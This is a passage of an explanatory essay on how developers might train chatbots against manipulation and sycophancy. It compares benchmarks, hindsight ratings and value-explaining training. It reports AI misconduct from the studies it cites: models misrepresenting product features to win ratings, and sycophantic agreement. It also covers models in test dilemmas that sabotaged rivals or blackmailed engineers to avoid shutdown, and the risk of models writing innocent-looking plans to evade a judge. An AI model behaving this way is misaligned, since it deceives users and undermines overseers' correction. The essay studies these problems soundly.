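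If the developer adopts the broad definition, the safest reply is often a cold one. No judge would flag a chatbot that gave the patient a table of statistics and suggested she consult her doctor, but she would lie awake worrying. Under a narrow definition, the chatbot can learn behavior that falls just outside the rubric. If the rubric forbids it from telling the widower that it will be hurt when he leaves, it can still tell him that it will be there if he wakes at three. That might be kind, or it might keep him from calling his sister in the morning. If the rubric doesn't cover the remark, his ratings will determine whether the chatbot learns to make it.

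### A checklist of fifteen strategies

Some recent tests are meant to define the line precisely enough for a judge model to apply it. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 manipulation strategies, from fabricating facts to emotional blackmail. In each of its 1,000 scenarios, the tested model talks for four turns with GPT-4o, which plays a user with particular weaknesses. The tested model receives a hidden goal and a description of those weaknesses, and must write a private plan before each reply. Another copy of GPT-4o reads the plans and replies and scores each strategy from 0 to 10.

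The model's plan gives the judge some evidence of intent, which a transcript lacks. But the judge's instructions count even "one extra empathetic sentence" as manipulation if the model planned it, and warn the judge not to give a score of 0 lightly. Since the model has to plan every reply, a sentence that a kind nurse would say can raise its manipulation score. Like Kenton and colleagues' broad definition, these instructions suit a screening test. As a training target, they would discourage planned kindness, and a model penalised for what it wrote in its plans might learn to write plans that look more innocent.

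Yue and colleagues also had the judge estimate how well the simulated user resisted, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge compares the user's outlook at the end with their outlook at the start, and counts a changed understanding or perception of risk as a sign of influence. A woman who gave up the vaccine myth because of good evidence could therefore get a low resistance score. Estimated resistance fell as total manipulation scores rose, with a correlation of −0.89, but the same judge supplied both numbers, so they are not independent evidence of harm.

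The checklist can also penalise caution. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and to respect the user's autonomy, its scores for encouraging dependence and emotional blackmail fell, but its scores for four other strategies rose, including vagueness and pretended neutrality. Yue and colleagues suggest that the model may only have been expressing itself more carefully. Across all the models, users resisted better where scores for pretended neutrality were higher. A developer who trained a model to lower the total of its 15 scores would therefore be penalising behaviour associated with greater independence in users.

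People who used the same checklist disagreed widely. Fourteen trained annotators scored 1,680 conversations, with two annotators per conversation. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120, while most of the judge model's fell between 20 and 40. After the researchers adjusted for each person's scoring habits, the correlation between the judge and the annotators was 0.46. This shows that the two are related but accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in scores, though the researchers call it strong evidence of consistency.

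### Separating warranted agreement from sycophancy

Bhattacharjee and colleagues study a narrower question, and people agree much more about the answers. Their test set, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 messages from invented users, each with notes on whether the user's claim is valid, how open the user seems to disagreement, and how much is at stake. Their grading also considers the harm that could come from wrongly agreeing or wrongly objecting. For example, a chatbot that challenges a patient's correct medical decision may talk her out of it.

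In one of their worked examples, a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks how. They count a reply as sycophantic if it calls the science "complex and still debated", even though it never says the user is right. A filter that looked only for agreement would miss such a reply.

To check their grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 replies as inappropriate agreement or not, discussed their disagreements, and then each chose a final label. All three reached a decision on 297 replies, agreeing on 269 and still disagreeing on 28. That is good agreement, though part of it came from the discussion. The grader caught all 131 replies that the majority considered inappropriate, but it also flagged 24 of the 168 that the majority considered acceptable. At those rates, a judge would catch all 200 manipulative replies in the invented example and wrongly flag 1,400 others. The number of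 wrongly flagged replies could be lower in practice, because everyday conversations may contain fewer borderline replies than the test did.

The agreement was high partly because most of the questions had answers that someone could look up. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that their method does not extend to advice, taste or values, which have no reference answer to compare a reply with. It therefore doesn't cover the writer's case, unless someone reads his draft and the developer trusts that reader's taste. The grader would accept ordinary sympathy for the widower, since his loneliness is a personal experience that nobody needs to correct, but it cannot detect whether the sympathy is making him dependent. It also judges each reply separately, so every twin passes if its original does.

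### Ratings after the consequences

A developer could rely less on a definition by collecting ratings after people know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate this delay in *RLHS*. In their main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot can see which products have the feature, but the shopper can't. In ordinary training, a simulated shopper rates the advice right after deciding what to buy. In hindsight training, the shopper first learns whether the product has the feature.

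Let *s* be the facts about the products and *U*(*s*) the shopper's satisfaction with the result. The two kinds of rating are then roughly

immediate rating = *E*<sub>*s*∼*b*</sub>[*U*(*s*)],

hindsight rating = *E*<sub>*s*∼*p*</sub>[*U*(*s*)],

where *b* is what the shopper believes after talking to the chatbot and *p* is what the simulator predicts. The chatbot can raise the immediate rating by making *b* too optimistic. It cannot change *p* in this way, as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's prediction. Liang and colleagues point out that this protection doesn't depend on the simulator being accurate, though an inaccurate one can still teach the chatbot bad advice.

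They then tested two trained models on 200 people, who chose products from a list and learned afterwards whether they had bought the right thing.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after choosing (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret, based on buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

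People liked both chatbots about equally right after choosing a product, so a thumbs-up at that point would not have shown which one had misled them. The model trained on immediate ratings claimed that products had features they lacked. Training that used only the shopper's opinion of the result removed these claims, so nobody had to define deception.

Collecting ratings after the test results are in could also reveal when reassurance has misled patients. Suppose 100 frightened patients have lumps, of which 80 are probably benign and 20 are probably malignant, and every lump turns out as expected. If a chatbot soothes everyone, 90% of each group approve that night, for a total of 90 patients. If it is honest with everyone, 90% of the first group and 40% of the second approve, for a total of 80. After the results, approval among the 20 patients with cancer might be 10% for the soothing chatbot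 and 70% for the honest one. If the other 80 patients' ratings stay the same, the totals become 74 and 86, and training would favour honesty.

This depends on facts about tumours that medicine can supply. For the writer, the simulator would have to predict the next five years of his life and what readers will think of his book. For the widower, it would have to predict his year both with and without the chatbot, and the result would depend on what the developer chose to assume. The simulated widower would regret using the chatbot if each conversation was assumed to make him slightly less likely to see his friends, but he would be grateful if the conversations were assumed to give him the confidence to ring them.

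The theory also has a gap, because Liang and colleagues' equations let the chatbot change what people believe but keep their preferences fixed. Hindsight would therefore not help with Alice, who came to want the fast food and would approve of her assistant just as much afterwards.

### Doing without ratings

A developer could also stop training on users' ratings. This removes the most direct reward for pleasing the person in the conversation, but something has to replace the ratings, and the replacements have their own faults. In the three collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, paid crowdworkers, who were asked to imagine that they had written the requests, showed the strongest preference for agreement. The preference was slightly weaker among people rating replies on Chatbot Arena, an open website. The crowdworkers saw different conversations, so the comparison is not clean,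 but it gives no reason to think that paid raters are unaffected by agreeable replies. Dropping the ratings also would not remove habits that a model has already learned from example replies, which is where Yang and colleagues found most of the sycophancy in their small models.

For some questions, developers can replace user ratings with better evidence, such as tests of whether a program works or an expert's check of a medical claim. But only the widower knows whether he felt comforted. If a developer ignores his ratings, the AI no longer has an incentive to exploit them, but the developer loses the best evidence of how he felt.

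### Asking people what influence they want

Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people about the influence itself. A social network could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month and take the answers into account. After users have changed, it could ask whether they approve of the change. People can also consent to being changed, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics.

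This would give a judge model something it can observe. If the writer has said he wants blunt criticism, the judge can compare the reply with his request without a theory of what counts as flattery. The widower might ask in his first week for company in the evenings and a reminder to ring his sister. If the developer trained on that request rather than on his ratings, his later ratings could not remove the reminder.

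Some requests are harder to honour. The woman who believes that vaccines cause autism might ask the chatbot never to argue with her about it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues accept that respecting certain requests may be wrong, and add that companies have a conflict of interest when users want to spend less time with a product. Old requests can also bind people to what they used to want, as Charlie's early approval of unhealthy patterns of thought would have done with his therapy chatbot.

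Storing what people say about themselves may also make a model more likely to agree with them when it shouldn't. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message, all 14 models they tested inappropriately agreed more often, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described invented people and gave no instructions about influence. A note saying "be blunt with me" might have the opposite effect, but a developer would need to test it.

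### Teaching reasons

Written principles would be more useful if a model could learn the reasons behind them and apply those reasons to unlabelled cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on a different kind of misconduct in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional dilemmas, earlier Claude models had sometimes sabotaged a rival's work or blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

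The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example replies also explained the AI's values and why it was refusing, misconduct fell to about 3%. A third set contained no dilemmas for the AI, only careful answers to users who asked for advice about their own ethical problems. Training on this set reduced misconduct to about 1% with a small fraction of the text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas that closely resembled the test had improved the test result without improving behaviour as much elsewhere.

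A developer could build something comparable for influence. In the examples, a user might ask whether to keep praising a friend's weak novel, or how to support a bereaved father without making him dependent. The developer could then test the model in conversations where the model itself gives the praise or comfort. Kutasov and colleagues did not try this, and their result may not carry over. Nearly everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, so their model had to extend a shared judgement to new situations. People agree much less about comforting a lonely man every night.

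In the advice examples, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and without that step the misconduct rate was 19%. If Claude misjudged when comfort becomes manipulation, the next model would learn the same mistake from the rewritten answers.

Other evidence suggests that the effects of such training may not extend far. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes early experiments with midtraining, in which a model reads extra documents between its main pretraining and its later training. In realistic tests of chat and of independent work, a model that had read about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as one that had read about badly behaved AIs. Reading about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear once the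 model had been trained to reason.

These findings don't flatly contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who combined documents with carefully written examples, measured only a few kinds of misconduct, and also found that some training had narrow effects. But the findings make it risky to assume that a model which has learned why blackmail is wrong will also recognise a subtle way of keeping someone talking. Kutasov and colleagues add that their methods cannot replace good rewards, and would not stop a model from learning to exploit training tasks that encourage it. If thumbs-up ratings reward flattery, they will work against training in honesty.

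### Whether clear cases are enough

Perhaps a developer doesn't need to settle the disputed cases. People learn to recognise cruelty from examples and mostly agree about it without a definition. They also agree that a therapist should not recommend methamphetamine and that a booking assistant should not invent a ticket. Training a model against a few thousand such examples would prevent much of the worst conduct that researchers have found. By Klenk's broad standard, a rough definition that achieves this could be a better target than an accurate one that nobody can apply. Kutasov and colleagues' results give some hope that a model can generalise beyond the clear examples it is trained on.

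This argument is convincing for severe harm but weaker for everything else, because what a model learns near the line depends on what else is in its reward. Clear examples may be enough to keep the model well away from the line if nothing rewards it for approaching. But if ratings stay in the reward and raters score disputed conduct highly, training will keep pushing the model towards whatever the clear examples leave out.

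A developer could leave the disputed replies out of training, so that they are neither penalized nor rewarded. In the invented example, this would remove only 1,000 of the 10,000 replies. But most of those would come from conversations about grief, fear and discouragement, where the chatbot would then rely on behavior learned in earlier training, which may already be sycophantic. The developer would still have to choose the examples for that earlier training, although ratings would not keep reinforcing the behavior. So the argument from clear cases supports using thumbs-up ratings for spreadsheet formulas, but not for conversations like the widower's, in which almost every reply is disputed.
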